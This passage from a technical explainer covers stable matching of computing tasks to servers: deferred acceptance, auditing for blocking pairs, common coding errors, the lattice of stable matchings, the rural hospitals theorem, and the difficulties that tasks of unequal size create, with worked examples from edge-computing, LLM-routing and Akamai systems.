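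In Ortega's simulations with 10,000 students, who correspond to tasks here, the average student got their 8.44th choice under immediate acceptance and their 9.74th under deferred acceptance. The average rank was therefore about 13% better under immediate acceptance, but Ortega proved that the relative difference shrinks to zero as such random markets grow.

*Very Justified Envy* (Hamdan, 2026) connects the two procedures through a threshold k. A newcomer can displace a held applicant only if the newcomer ranks more than k places above it. Setting k = 0 gives deferred acceptance, and setting k to its maximum gives immediate acceptance, because no newcomer can then displace a held applicant. In the example, t5 ranks two places above t3 at A, and t2 ranks two places above t6 at B. A threshold of 0 or 1 therefore gives the stable assignment, and a threshold of 2 or more gives the one with two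 blocking pairs.

For any k, Hamdan's procedure leaves no blocking pair in which the server has a free slot or ranks the task more than k places above one it holds. In simulations with random preferences and truthful reports, raising k gave more people their first choice, and most of the gain came from the first few increases. A small k might suit an operator whose scores are rough estimates, since a gap of one or two ranks may mean little. But the matching might not be stable under the stated rankings.

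### Auditing a finished assignment

An operator can check whether an assignment is stable using only the preference lists, the capacities and the assignment, without knowing how the software produced it.

1. Check that no task appears twice, that no server exceeds its capacity, and that the partners in every match are on each other's lists.
2. Give each server a cutoff. For a full server, this is the rank of the lowest-ranked task it holds. A server with a free slot has no cutoff, because any acceptable task could join it.
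3. For each task, go down its list from the top and stop at its assigned server, or at the end of the list if it is unmatched. At each server before that point, check whether the task is acceptable and ranks above the cutoff. If it does, or if it is acceptable and the server has no cutoff, report a blocking pair.

With stored ranks, the audit takes time proportional to the total length of the lists, so it is fast enough for an operator to run after every assignment.

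In the stable assignment from the example, the cutoffs are 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Tasks t1 and t4 have their first choices and need no checks. The other tasks need six:

| Task and preferred server | Task's rank at that server | Server's cutoff | Blocking pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t2 and A | 5 | 2 | No |
| t3 and A | 3 | 2 | No |
| t5 and B | 5 | 2 | No |
| t6 and B | 3 | 2 | No |
| t6 and C | 2 | 1 | No |
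| t6 and A | 6 | 2 | No |

These are the six rejections from the run. After a correct run of deferred acceptance, the pairs to check are always those in which the server rejected the task.

For the assignment from immediate acceptance, all three cutoffs are 3. Server B ranks t2 first and server A ranks t5 first, so the audit lists the pairs t2 with B and t5 with A.

Echenique and colleagues list three kinds of blocking pair: a matched task with a full server, a matched task with a server that has a free slot, and an unmatched task with a full server. They leave out an unmatched task with a server that has a free slot because they consider only assignments to which no further pair can be added. An auditor cannot assume that the assignment is of this kind, since a faulty program may well leave a task unmatched when it could be added to a server with a free slot.

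Two test cases cover all four kinds of blocking pair. The first is the result of immediate acceptance, which has one blocking pair with a matched task and a full server (t2 and B) and one with an unmatched task and a full server (t5 and A). The second is the stable assignment with t4 removed from B, which leaves B with a free place. The audit should then report that B forms blocking pairs with t5, which has a place on A, and with t4 and t6, which are unmatched.

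### Common implementation errors

The example also exposes several programming errors. The effects below are for a run in rounds.

| Error | Effect in the example | Blocking pairs in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| No check for the end of a task's list | The program looks for a fourth server for t6 | No finished assignment to audit |
| Rejected newcomers apply again, but displaced tasks do not | t3 and t6 drop out in round 2, and C stays empty | t3 and C; t6 and C |
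| From round 2, a full server compares a newcomer with the first task in its slots, not the lowest-ranked | A drops t1 instead of t3, and B drops t4 instead of t6 | t1 and A; t4 and B |
| Servers treat a larger rank number as better | The run takes seven rounds and leaves t1 unmatched | Nine pairs |
| Servers make the offers instead of tasks | None | None |

The first error is easy to make when copying textbook code. The pseudocode in the Stanford CS161 slides *Gale-Shapley (Deferred Acceptance) Algorithm* loops while any doctor is free. This works there because there are as many one-place hospitals as doctors and they all rank each other, so no doctor runs out of hospitals to propose to. Wayne's loop also checks whether the proposer has anyone left to propose to, which makes it safe for shorter lists. The third error can arise when a programmer adapts code written for one-slot servers, which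 stores a single partner for each server.

The audit should have its own comparison code. If it shares the matching program's comparison code, it will not detect a reversed ranking like the one in the fourth row. Reversing a ranking is a common mistake because low numbers are better in a ranking, while high numbers are usually better in a score.

Some errors do not show up in this example. Many programming languages fill a new table of numbers with zeros, so if rank 1 means first choice, a task missing from a server's list will rank above the server's first choice. Step 1 of the audit catches any resulting match. A program can also crash if it looks for the lowest-ranked task on a server with no capacity, perhaps one down for maintenance, because that server holds no tasks. The pseudocode above avoids this by adding the new task before it checks whether the server is over capacity.

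Another easy test is to shuffle the waiting tasks and run the program again. The order of the tasks should not affect the result, so any change in the assignment points to an error. A likely cause is that the program compares raw scores, and when two are equal, the task that arrives first keeps the slot. Another likely cause is that the program recalculates scores during the run, which can change the servers' rankings.

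If the wrong side makes the offers, the procedure still produces a stable assignment in any order, so neither the audit nor shuffling will catch the mistake. In this example the assignment is also the same, because each server already gets its favourite tasks. Running Gale and Shapley's smallest example, in which the first choices of two tasks conflict with those of two servers, shows which side is making the offers. If the tasks apply, both should get their first choice.

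## Choosing whether tasks or servers make the offers

Deferred acceptance also works when servers make the offers. Each server starts by making offers to its highest-ranked tasks, one for each slot. Each task holds the best acceptable offer and rejects the others, and servers replace each rejected offer with one to the next task on their list. Gale and Shapley compared this version to "rush week", when American student fraternities bid for new members. Both versions produce a stable matching, but the two matchings can differ.

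### An example with three stable matchings

Here the two sides want opposite things:

| Participant | Capacity | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2 | t1, t2, t3, t4 |
| Server B | 2 | t3, t4, t1, t2 |
| Tasks t1 and t2 | – | B, A |
| Tasks t3 and t4 | – | A, B |

If the tasks make the offers, t1 and t2 apply to B, and t3 and t4 apply to A. Neither server has more applicants than slots, so the run ends after one round. If the servers make the offers, A makes offers to t1 and t2, and B makes offers to t3 and t4. Each task gets a single offer and holds it, so this run also ends after one round.

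The stable matching in between arises if A rejects t4 after the first result. Task t4 then applies to B, which drops t2, and t2 applies to A and takes the open slot. Now A has t2 and t3, and B has t1 and t4. There is no blocking pair, because t1 and t3 have their first choices, while t2 and t4 each prefer the other server but are ranked last there. If A then rejects t3, a similar chain moves t3 to B and t1 to A, which produces the matching from the servers' offers.

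| Stable matching | A holds | B holds | Tasks with their first choice | What each server gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks make the offers | t3, t4 | t1, t2 | 4 | 3rd and 4th choices |
| In between | t2, t3 | t1, t4 | 2 | 2nd and 3rd choices |
| Servers make the offers | t1, t2 | t3, t4 | 0 | 1st and 2nd choices |

No other assignment is stable. In each of the remaining three ways of putting two tasks on each server, either t1 and B or t3 and A form a blocking pair. An assignment that leaves a task out also leaves a slot free, and because every task and server here are acceptable to each other, that task and the server with the free slot form a blocking pair.

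### Why the tasks do best when they apply

Gale and Shapley proved that when tasks make the offers, every task likes the resulting matching at least as well as any other stable matching. This matching is called task-optimal, and tasks have no conflict over choosing it from among the stable matchings. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, found it somewhat surprising that such a matching exists, because members of one side compete with each other for the best partners.

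A server is "possible" for a task if at least one stable matching assigns the task to that server. The proof shows that no server ever rejects a task for which it is possible.

Suppose no such rejection has happened so far in the run, and server s now rejects task t. If t is unacceptable to s, then no stable matching puts t on s. Otherwise s holds q(s) tasks that it ranks above t. Each of these tasks applied to s only after every server higher on its list had rejected it. By assumption, none of those servers was possible for it, so no stable matching gives it a server it prefers to s.

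Suppose a stable matching puts t on s. Because t uses one of the slots, at least one of the q(s) tasks, say u, is on another server or unmatched. Task u prefers s to that outcome, and s ranks u above t, so u and s form a blocking pair. The matching is therefore not stable, so s was not possible for t. The same reasoning applies to each later rejection in turn.

Each task therefore gets the server it ranks highest among those it could have in a stable matching. A task left unmatched at the end of the run is unmatched in every stable matching, as t6 is in the previous section's six-task example.

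The argument depends on strict rankings. Sun (2017), in *Matching and Market Design*, gives an example with three one-slot servers in which a tie leaves no task-optimal matching. Task 1 ranks servers B and C equally, and both rank it first. Task 2 wants B, task 3 wants C, and server A is everyone's last choice. Task 2 has to go to A if task 1 takes B, and task 3 has to if task 1 takes C. Both matchings are stable, but task 2 prefers the one in which task 1 takes C, and task 3 prefers the other. Once the operator breaks the tie, one of the two becomes task-optimal for the new rankings.

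### Why the servers then do worst

The task-optimal matching is also the worst stable matching for every server. Suppose server s has task t in the task-optimal matching but not in some other stable matching. Task t prefers s to its place in the other matching, because the task-optimal matching gives t the best server it can get in any stable matching. Since t and s do not block the other matching, s must be full there with tasks that it ranks above t.

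This holds for every task that s has only in the task-optimal matching. In the other matching, s replaces each of these tasks with one it ranks higher and may also fill some empty slots. If s has responsive preferences, each change is an improvement for s.

The same conflict exists between any two stable matchings. If a task and a server are paired in the first matching but not in the second, and one of them does better in the second, the other does worse there. *Representing All Stable Matchings by Walking a Maximal Chain* (2019) proves this for one-slot servers.

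Roth and Sotomayor (1989), in *The College Admissions Problem Revisited*, proved that if a server with several slots gets different sets of tasks in two stable matchings, it ranks every task in the better set above every task that is only in the worse set. Responsive preferences don't determine whether a server prefers its first and fourth choices to its second and third, but that comparison never arises between two stable matchings. So the server's owner can always use its ranking of single tasks to tell which of two stable matchings is better for it.

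When servers make the offers, the result is the server-optimal matching. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) shows that this matching gives each server the best of its possible tasks, up to its capacity. A server with fewer possible tasks than slots gets all of them. In the example, all four tasks are possible for A, and it gets t1 and t2. The server-optimal matching is the worst stable matching for the tasks.

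Gale and Shapley favoured having students apply to colleges, on the principle that colleges exist for students. The same principle suggests letting tasks make the offers when the servers exist to run them. But an operator who owns both the tasks and the servers may care more about what the servers' rankings measure. If tasks rank servers by delay and servers rank tasks by energy use, the result favours low delay when tasks make the offers and low energy use when servers do. When separate owners submit the rankings, the choice also affects who can gain by lying, which later sections cover.

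### The stable matchings in between

The three stable matchings in the example can be ranked from best for the tasks to best for the servers. Larger problems can have stable matchings that cannot be ranked this way. For example, a problem could combine two separate copies of Gale and Shapley's smallest example, in which the first choices of two tasks conflict with those of two servers. Each copy has one stable matching that favours its tasks and one that favours its servers, so the combined problem has four. Two of the four favour the tasks in one copy and the servers in the other, so neither is better than the other for all the tasks.

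But the two can be combined. Giving every task the better of its two places produces the task-optimal matching, and giving every task the worse one produces the server-optimal matching.

If each task takes the server it prefers from any two stable matchings, the result is also a stable matching, a theorem that Roth traces to the mathematician John Conway. To see why no two tasks take the same server when every server has one slot, suppose tasks t and u both take server s, t from the first matching and u from the second. Server s ranks one of them higher, say t. In the second matching, s holds u, but t prefers s to its own assignment, so t and s form a blocking pair, which contradicts stability. Sun extends the theorem to servers with several slots.

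The stable matchings form a lattice, in which one matching ranks above another if every task gets a server it ranks at least as high. For any two stable matchings, there is a unique lowest one that ranks at or above both and a unique highest one that ranks at or below both. The task-optimal matching is at the top and the server-optimal matching is at the bottom. Ordering the matchings by the servers' preferences reverses the lattice. *Stability-Preserving, Time-Efficient Mechanisms for School Choice in Two Rounds* (2019) adds that the lattice is distributive, meaning that the operations of giving each task the better of its two servers and giving each task the worse distribute over each other, as "or" and "and" do in logic.

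The number of stable matchings can be very large. Twenty copies of the smallest example have 40 tasks and 2²⁰ stable matchings, which is more than a million. An operator who wants a compromise can use rotations instead of listing them all. A rotation is a cycle of moves that leads from one stable matching to another, such as the chain that exchanged t4 and t2. *Islands of Stability* notes that each rotation takes polynomial time to compute, and that with n tasks and n one-slot servers there are at most n(n − 1)/2 of them. For 40 tasks, that limit is 780. The operator can start at the task-optimal matching and apply rotations until the balance between the two sides seems right.

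### Why the choice cannot help an underused server

Hospitals in rural areas often struggle to fill their posts, and some people argued that a different matching procedure would send them more doctors. The "rural hospitals" theorem shows that no stable procedure can do this. For tasks and servers with strict rankings, it has three parts:

- Every stable matching places the same tasks.
- Each server fills the same number of slots in every stable matching.
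- A server with a free slot in one stable matching has exactly the same tasks in all of them.

*Capacity Modification in the Stable Matching Problem* (2024) credits the result about equal numbers to a 1984 paper by Roth. The last part comes from Roth's *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals* (1986).

Adding a task t5 and a server C with three slots to the example illustrates the theorem. Every task ranks C last, A and B rank t5 last, and C accepts any task. The three stable matchings still divide t1 to t4 differently between A and B, but in all three, C runs only t5 and has two empty slots.

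The proof compares the task-optimal matching with any other stable matching, and mostly consists of counting.

1. Every task that has a place in the other matching also has one in the task-optimal matching, because it does at least as well there. The task-optimal matching therefore places at least as many tasks.
2. Each server has at least as many tasks in the other matching. As shown above, if a server has a task only in the task-optimal matching, it is full in the other one. If it has no such task, then it keeps all its task-optimal tasks in the other matching.
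3. The number of tasks with a place equals the number of filled slots. Step 1 says that the task-optimal total is at least as large as the other, and step 2 says that it is at most as large, so the totals are equal. This is possible only if both matchings place the same tasks and each server fills the same number of slots in both.
4. If a server has a free slot in one of the matchings, it has one in both, by step 3. Since it is not full in the other matching, it has no task that is only in the task-optimal one. It therefore keeps all its task-optimal tasks, and because the numbers are equal, it has no others.

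If a server is underused, changing which side makes the offers will not help, and neither will any other way of choosing among the stable matchings. The operator has to change the lists or the capacities, or accept blocking pairs. For example, cutting A's capacity to one sends t2 to C, which then runs two tasks. But t1 goes to A and t3 and t4 go to B, so none of the four original tasks gets its first choice.

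By the theorem, a task left unmatched in one stable matching is unmatched in all of them, so its owner cannot fairly complain that the operator picked the wrong one.

*A Continuum Model of Stable Matching With Finite Capacities* (2022) points out that the theorem can fail when rankings contain ties. In the earlier example with a tie at server A, how the operator broke the tie determined whether server B got a task. An operator with an underused server should therefore check how the software breaks ties before changing which side makes the offers.

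### Whether an unstable assignment could suit every task better

The task-optimal matching is the best stable matching for the tasks. Roth proved in 1982 that no other assignment, even an unstable one, is strictly better for every task, as long as servers receive only acceptable tasks. Economists call this property weak Pareto optimality.

Roth credits David Gale with a short proof for one-slot servers, based on the last offer of the run, and the idea extends to larger capacities. Suppose another assignment were strictly better for every task. Each task would then be on a server that had rejected it during the run. A server rejects an acceptable task only when it is full, and once full it stays full. Every server used in the better assignment was therefore full at the end of the run, so it held at least as many tasks as the better assignment gives it. The better assignment places every task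 on these servers, so the run must have done so too.

The last application of the run cannot have led to a rejection, because the rejected task would have had to apply again to get its place. The server that received the last application therefore had a free slot until then and had never rejected an acceptable task. But every server used in the better assignment had rejected one, so by contradiction no such assignment exists.

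Some tasks could sometimes still gain without any other task losing, as t2 and t5 would by exchanging places in the six-task example. An operator who gives up stability can therefore sometimes make some tasks better off, but cannot make every task better off at once.

The corresponding statement for servers is false. Roth's 1985 paper has an example, covered in a later section, in which every server prefers an unstable assignment to the server-optimal one. The proof for tasks does not carry over because a server ranks whole sets of tasks. Sun explains that no assignment can put a better task in every slot than the server-optimal matching does. But a server may prefer an assignment that gives it a worse task in one slot and a much better one in another. If every server has one slot, the theorem holds for both sides.

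### When the choice makes no difference

If there is only one stable matching, both versions of the procedure find it. Conversely, if the two versions give the same result, each task's best and worst stable outcomes are the same, so no other stable matching exists. An operator can therefore run both versions to find out whether the choice matters. If the results differ, the only tasks affected are those that change servers.

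If all the servers rank the tasks in the same order, as in the system with a drone and a base station that Wang, Sun and colleagues designed, there is only one stable matching. The task ranked first must get its favourite server, the next task must get its favourite among the slots that remain, and so on. There is also only one stable matching if all the tasks rank the servers in the same order, because the top server must get its favourite tasks, and so on down the ranking. Real rankings are rarely identical, but if a few fast servers are best for nearly every task, the choice of which side makes the offers may affect few assignments.

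Another, as an earlier section explained, is a score that both sides share, with no ties. Because any stable matching must include the highest-scoring pair, a greedy pass, which is simpler than deferred acceptance, also finds the stable matching. The program sorts all acceptable pairs from highest score to lowest, then goes down the list once, matching each pair if the task still needs a place and the server still has a slot.

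| | Server A (1 slot) | Server B (2 slots) |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Task 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Task 3 | 7 | 5 |

Here the program first puts task 1 on A. It skips the pairs scored 8 and 7 because A is full, and the pair scored 6 because task 1 is already assigned. It then puts task 3 and task 2 on B. Deferred acceptance gives the same result whichever side makes the offers.

*Islands of Stability* applies this case to language models. A router is software that decides which of several models should handle a query. The paper treats this decision as a matching between models and types of task. The rankings are based on scores from LLMRouterBench, a collection of test results for 20 models on 15 types of task. A task type's ranking of the models is based on their average scores on it, and a model's ranking of the task types is based on its own average scores.

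The experiments used markets with 3, 5, 8 and 10 models and an equal number of task types. In each market, deferred acceptance produced the same matching whether tasks or models made the offers, and so did a greedy pass. The software added a tiny offset to the shared score so that both sides broke each tie the same way. If each side breaks ties separately, there can be more than one stable matching. With two tasks, two one-slot servers and four equal scores, separate tie-breaking could recreate Gale and Shapley's smallest example.

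*Islands of Stability* describes the rankings as reciprocal, meaning that each model and task type give each other the same rank. A shared score doesn't guarantee this. In the table above, task 2 ranks A first, but A ranks task 2 second. The matching is still unique, because a shared score without ties guarantees uniqueness.

The router in the experiments did not have the scores, so it had to learn the rankings from noisy comparisons, which the software simulated from the stored results. One method continued until it had settled every comparison. The other, called PrefLID, stopped when the remaining uncertainty could no longer change the matching. Both found the stable matching in every run. With three models, PrefLID needed 189 comparisons and the other method needed 864. With ten models and a limit of 200,000 comparisons, PrefLID confirmed its answer in nine of ten runs and the other method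 in three. But with eight models, PrefLID took slightly longer.

The model in these experiments is narrower than a real router, because each language model takes only one type of task. Tasks and language models also rank each other by the same score. Most language models score higher on easy tasks, so they tend to rank those first, and a hard task may have to take whichever language model is left, even if the choice matters more for it. An operator could reduce this effect by subtracting each task's average score from the scores for that task. The tasks' rankings would stay the same, but each language model would rank tasks by how far it outperforms the average. Both sides would still share one score, so without ties there would still be only one stable matching.

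## Handling tasks of unequal size and tasks that affect one another

So far every task has taken one slot, and each server has kept its highest-ranked applicants up to its capacity. Real servers often have to choose differently, because tasks differ in size or compete for the same component. Deferred acceptance works for some of these servers and fails for others, depending on how a server's choices change as more tasks apply.

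### Substitutability and the law of aggregate demand

Let C(Y) be the set of tasks a server keeps when the tasks in Y apply. The server's choices are substitutable if, whenever it keeps a task from a set, it also keeps that task from every subset containing it. In symbols, if Z ⊆ Y and t is in both Z and C(Y), then t is in C(Z). So once a server has rejected a task, it would still reject that task after more tasks apply.

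Deferred acceptance depends on substitutable choices because a task never applies to the same server twice. If choices are substitutable, a server that rejected a task early would also reject it when choosing from all the tasks that had applied by the end, so the two do not form a blocking pair.

A server with a ranking and a fixed number of equal slots always makes substitutable choices, and some other servers do too. For example, a server with two slots but only one graphics processor keeps at most one task that needs the processor. The best task of its kind in a large group is also the best in any smaller group that includes it, so the procedure still works. A server that accepts both halves of a parallel job or neither does not make substitutable choices, because it keeps a half when both apply but rejects that half when it applies alone.

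The gross substitutes condition comes from labour economics. Kelso and Crawford (1982), in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*, studied markets in which firms compete for workers through wages. They proved that a stable equilibrium exists if workers are gross substitutes for every firm, which roughly means that when one worker's wage rises, the firm still wants the other workers it had chosen.

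Some of the earlier results also require that the number of tasks a server keeps not fall when more tasks apply. Hatfield and Milgrom (2005) named this condition the law of aggregate demand in *Matching with Contracts*. They showed that if workers are substitutes and the law holds, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for workers when they make the offers, meaning it is best for them whatever the others report. When tasks take equal slots, the law holds automatically because a server keeps as many acceptable applicants as it has room for.

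The law can fail when tasks have sizes. Here task X takes two slots, while a and b take one each:

| Participant | Slots | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2 | X, a, b |
| Server B | 2 | a, X |
| Task X | 2 | B, A |
| Task a | 1 | A, B |
| Task b | 1 | A |

If only tasks a and b apply to server A, it keeps both. If task X also applies, A keeps only X, so the extra applicant reduces A's number of tasks from two to one. Both servers' choices are still substitutable, so deferred acceptance gives a stable matching whichever side makes the offers.

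The two matchings no longer place the same tasks. If the tasks apply, a and b go to A, X goes to B, and all three get their first choice. If the servers make the offers, A takes X, B takes a, and b goes unmatched. This second matching is also stable, because A ranks X above a and b, and B ranks a above X and cannot hold both. The rural hospitals theorem from the previous section therefore fails here. An operator whose tasks differ in size can sometimes run more of them by changing which side makes the offers.

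### How sizes break the procedure

With sizes, a task and a server form a blocking pair if the task prefers the server and would fit into its free slots plus those held by tasks the server ranks lower. Xu and Li give an example in which every matching has such a pair. In the notation used here it is:

| Participant | Slots | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2 | a, X, b |
| Server B | 1 | b, a |
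| Task X | 2 | A |
| Task a | 1 | B, A |
| Task b | 1 | A, B |

Checking where a could go covers every case:

- If a is unmatched, it blocks with A, which ranks it first.
- If a is on A, there is no room there for X. If b is on A too, then B is empty and a blocks with B. If b is anywhere else, A has a free slot and b blocks with A.
- If a is on B and X is on A, then b is unmatched and blocks with B, which ranks b above a.
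- If a is on B and X is not on A, then A holds at most b. Task X blocks with A, which would drop b to make room.

Deferred acceptance still ends, but the resulting matching is not stable. Tasks X and b apply to A, which keeps X and rejects b. Task a applies to B. Then b applies to B, which drops a. Task a then applies to A, which drops X. Server A now holds a and has a free slot, which b prefers to its place on B.

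A's choices cause the problem because they are not substitutable: A accepts b from a larger set of tasks but rejects it from a smaller one. From X and b, A keeps X, which fills both slots. From a, X and b, A takes a, which leaves too little room for X, so the other slot goes to b.

Repairing the result by hand returns every task to where it started after five moves. If b moves to A, then a moves to server B, which is now empty. Task X then takes A and pushes out b, b takes B and pushes out a, and a returns to A and pushes out X.

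The order of applications now matters too. Another of Xu and Li's examples has a fourth task, c, which takes one slot, accepts only A and comes last in A's ranking. If c applies after A has dropped X, c gets the free slot, even though A ranks b higher and b would prefer to be on A. If c applies first, A later drops c for X, and the slot ends up empty.

An operator can still check quickly whether an assignment is stable. For each task and each server it prefers to its current one, the program adds the server's free slots to those held by lower-ranked tasks and compares the total with the task's size. Finding a stable matching is much harder. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even for tightly restricted inputs, according to *Stability Notions for Hospital Residents with Sizes*, which studies doctors who each take up one or more posts.

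Unequal task sizes make assignment hard even without preferences. Suppose two servers have equal capacity and the tasks' total size equals the servers' combined capacity. Deciding whether all the tasks fit then means deciding whether they can be split into two groups of equal total size, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

### Acceptance rules in two edge-computing systems

In BARGAIN-MATCH, the system for vehicles and roadside servers, Sun and colleagues limit each server by its idle cores, at one task per core, and by its total computing speed. In each round a server keeps its most preferred tasks within both limits and rejects the rest. (Their optimisation problem limits each server's energy use as well, but the acceptance rule does not check it.)

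If the number of cores is the only limit that matters, all tasks are the same size and the usual stability proof applies. If the speed limit matters, tasks that need different speeds are effectively different sizes, and the usual proof does not cover them. Sun and colleagues claim that the matching is stable in every case, but the four-task example is a counterexample.

Suppose server A has 4 gigahertz and two idle cores, and server B has one idle core. Task X needs 4 gigahertz, and tasks a, b and c need 2 each. The rankings are as before, except that c first proposes to three other servers, which all reject it. In round 1, A keeps X and rejects b. In round 2, b displaces a at B. In round 3, a displaces X at A. In round 4, c proposes to A and fits beside a. Because b prefers A to B and A ranks b above c, b and A are a blocking pair. They are one even under Sun and colleagues' definition,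 which compares only current partners and so does not count a task that would prefer a server's idle capacity.

*Fair Computation Offloading for RSMA-Assisted Mobile Edge Computing Networks* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) studies a different problem with the same kind of limit. The system first puts devices into groups that share a radio channel, then matches the groups to servers. Each group needs a certain amount of computing speed. The servers make the offers, and when a group accepts, the server permanently deletes from its list every group that no longer fits.

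The deletion comes too early, because the group that accepted may later leave. Suppose server 1 has room for one group, prefers u to v, and makes an offer to u. Group u accepts, so server 1 deletes v. Server 2 then fails to get its first choice and makes an offer to u, which prefers server 2 and leaves server 1. Server 1 is now empty, but it never makes an offer to v because it has deleted v. If no other server takes v, then v goes unmatched, although v and server 1 would both gain from a match.

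### Rankings that make sizes harmless

Xu and colleagues could avoid this failure because in their system a group and a server rank each other by the same score. The greedy pass from the previous section then only has to check that the server has enough free capacity for a group or task before matching them. If the pass skips a pair for lack of room, the server's existing partners all have higher scores. Dropping the lower-ranked partners it adds later cannot free enough room, so the result is stable whatever the sizes.

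A stable matching also exists if all the servers rank the tasks in the same order. The tasks take turns in that order, and each goes to its favourite server among those with enough room. For example, under one policy in Xu and Li's Anchor, every server ranks larger virtual machines first, in order to pack the machines onto as few servers as possible. In a test that placed 10 virtual machines on 10 servers, Anchor reached a fully stable matching under this policy.

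Servers can also rank tasks of equal size differently, as long as each ranks smaller tasks above larger ones. If a task does not fit, nothing ranked below it fits either, so a server never skips one task and takes a lower-ranked one, which makes its choices substitutable. Filling a server from the smallest task upwards also fits as many tasks as possible, so the law of aggregate demand holds.

Anchor ranks small virtual machines first when the operator wants to spread the load. The drawback is that large tasks come last on every server. If small tasks keep arriving and the operator keeps rerunning the procedure, a large task may never get a place.

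### Splitting tasks, exceeding capacity or weakening stability

An operator who needs other rankings has to give something up. These are the results for the three-task example with no stable matching:

| Remedy | A runs | B runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split X into two halves | a and half of X | b | Only half of X runs |
| Let A exceed its capacity | a and X | b | A is one slot over |
| Accept weaker stability | a | b | A has an idle slot that b wants, and X does not run |

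Splitting works because it makes all the pieces the same size, so the usual proof applies. It suits work that consists of many separate requests, but not a task such as face recognition, which Xu and colleagues treat as indivisible because its parts depend on each other.

A server can exceed its capacity by a limited amount if it keeps a task whenever the tasks it ranks higher leave at least one slot free. The last task it keeps may then need more slots than are left. Removing other applicants can only leave more room, so choices under this rule are substitutable, and deferred acceptance gives a matching with no blocking pairs under the same rule. If a task would prefer a different server to its own, that server is already full of tasks that the server ranks higher.

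A server's load can exceed its capacity by at most one slot less than the size of the largest task, which may be quite a lot. The servers in Anchor's test cluster have a capacity of 7, so if the largest task had size 5, a server could end up with a load of 11. Overloading the processor slows every task down, but overloading the memory may stop some tasks from running at all. The operator could prevent overload by declaring a smaller capacity than the server has, but this usually leaves some of the server idle.

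### Anchor's multi-stage procedure

Xu and Li keep tasks whole and capacities fixed but weaken the stability requirement. They call a matching weakly stable if no task could get a server it prefers by displacing lower-ranked tasks, even if some task prefers a server that already has enough free slots for it.

Weak stability is a very weak requirement. Even an assignment that leaves every task unmatched satisfies it, because every server has free slots and no task needs to displace another. Weakly stable matchings therefore always exist, and the value of Anchor depends on which one its procedure finds.

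The first stage is deferred acceptance with one extra rule: after a server rejects a task, it never accepts one it ranks lower. In effect, a server keeps a task only if that task and all the higher-ranked applicants fit together. If they fit, they also fit when some of the others are missing, so the choices are substitutable and the order of applications does not matter. The result can still leave slots idle that some task wants, and the later stages try to fill them:

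1. Find every task that prefers a server with enough free slots for it. Withdraw these tasks from their current servers and count the slots they leave as free.
2. Those slots may attract further tasks. Withdraw them too, and continue until there are no more.
3. Let all these tasks apply again under the first-stage rule.
4. Stop when no task wants free slots that it would fit into, or when a stage gives the same matching as the one before.

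Step 2 prevents a new kind of error. In one of Xu and Li's examples, server C has three slots and holds a task of size 1 that wants idle slots elsewhere. A task of size 2 wants C's two free slots. If both tasks move, C has one free slot left. But an unmatched task of size 3, which C ranks above the task of size 2, also wants C and would now fit if C dropped the task of size 2. The procedure lets the task of size 3 apply in the same stage, so C can compare the two.

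Anchor is fast enough for large systems. In simulations, the procedure took less than a second with up to 8,000 virtual machines and less than 8 seconds with 12,000. It usually needed fewer than four stages and never more than seven.

Xu and Li state that no task can do better in any other weakly stable matching than in the one Anchor finds, but their own three-task example contradicts this. Anchor's procedure puts a on A and b on B, then withdraws all three tasks, gets the same matching again and stops. Another assignment puts both a and b on A and leaves B empty. Task a would prefer the free slot on B, but weak stability allows this. Task X wants A but cannot fit beside a, even if A drops b. This assignment is therefore weakly stable, and b prefers it to the one Anchor finds.

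The proof fails because it relies on how rejection works for tasks of equal size. Task X pushed b out of A during the run, and the proof assumes that X and A would block any matching that put b back, but they would not block one that also assigned a to A.

Xu and Li also conjecture that when the procedure stops with idle slots that some task wants, no fully stable matching exists. Adding one more task, d, refutes this. Task d takes one slot and accepts only B, and B ranks b first, d second and a third. Placing a and b on A and d on B leaves no blocking pair, because a prefers B but B ranks d higher, and X cannot fit beside a on A. Anchor nevertheless stops with a on A, b on B, and d and X unmatched. Each time Anchor withdraws b from B so that b can try A again, the other three tasks also apply again. Task b loses to X, which then loses to a, and b returns to B and displaces d.

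Ordinary deferred acceptance finds the stable matching in this case if b applies last. An operator whose Anchor run leaves slots idle should therefore run the ordinary procedure a few times in different orders and audit the results.

### Resource trees at Akamai

Maggs and Sitaraman explain that one number cannot describe the capacity of an Akamai cluster, because video uses a lot of network bandwidth and little processing, while a banking application does the opposite. They represent a cluster's limits as a tree. Each leaf limits one type of traffic, and the nodes above limit larger combinations of types. Traffic uses up capacity at every node from its leaf to the root.

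The example measures network use in bytes per second (Bps) and everything else, including processing and memory, in an invented unit called "flytes" per second (Fps). The leaves allow 30 Fps of video, 40 Fps of web traffic and 30 Fps of applications. A node above them limits the three combined to 30 Fps, and the root limits network use to 50 Bps.

A group of users with 20 units of video demand arrives first, and each unit needs 0.25 Fps and 1 Bps. Then a group with 26 units of application demand arrives, and each unit needs 1 Fps and 0.2 Bps. The cluster ranks the application traffic higher.

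| Limit | Capacity | With the video traffic | With both | After dropping 4 video units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 30 Fps | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Applications | 30 Fps | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| All types together | 30 Fps | 5 | 31 | 30 |
| Network | 50 Bps | 20 | 25.2 | 21.2 |

The application traffic fits at its own leaf but takes the parent node 1 Fps over its limit. The algorithm goes up the tree, finds this node and removes lower-ranked traffic until the node is within its limit. Dropping 4 units of video frees exactly 1 Fps. Maggs and Sitaraman multiply 26 by 0.25 instead of 0.2, so they give the application traffic's network use as 6.5 Bps instead of 5.2. The error does not change the outcome, since the network had 30 Bps to spare.

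Splitting is the remedy here too. The first group keeps 16 of its 20 units on the cluster and the other 4 have to go elsewhere, so two clusters may serve one group of users. If the group had to stay whole, the cluster would drop all 20 units and have capacity left over. Traffic it had rejected earlier might then fit, and the problem with b in the three-task example would return. With splitting, the cluster is exactly full, and everything left on it ranks above the traffic it turned away.

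### Tasks that affect one another

Task sizes affect which tasks a server can hold. Interactions between tasks create a different problem, because a task's preference for a server may then depend on which other tasks run there, and a fixed list of servers cannot describe such preferences.

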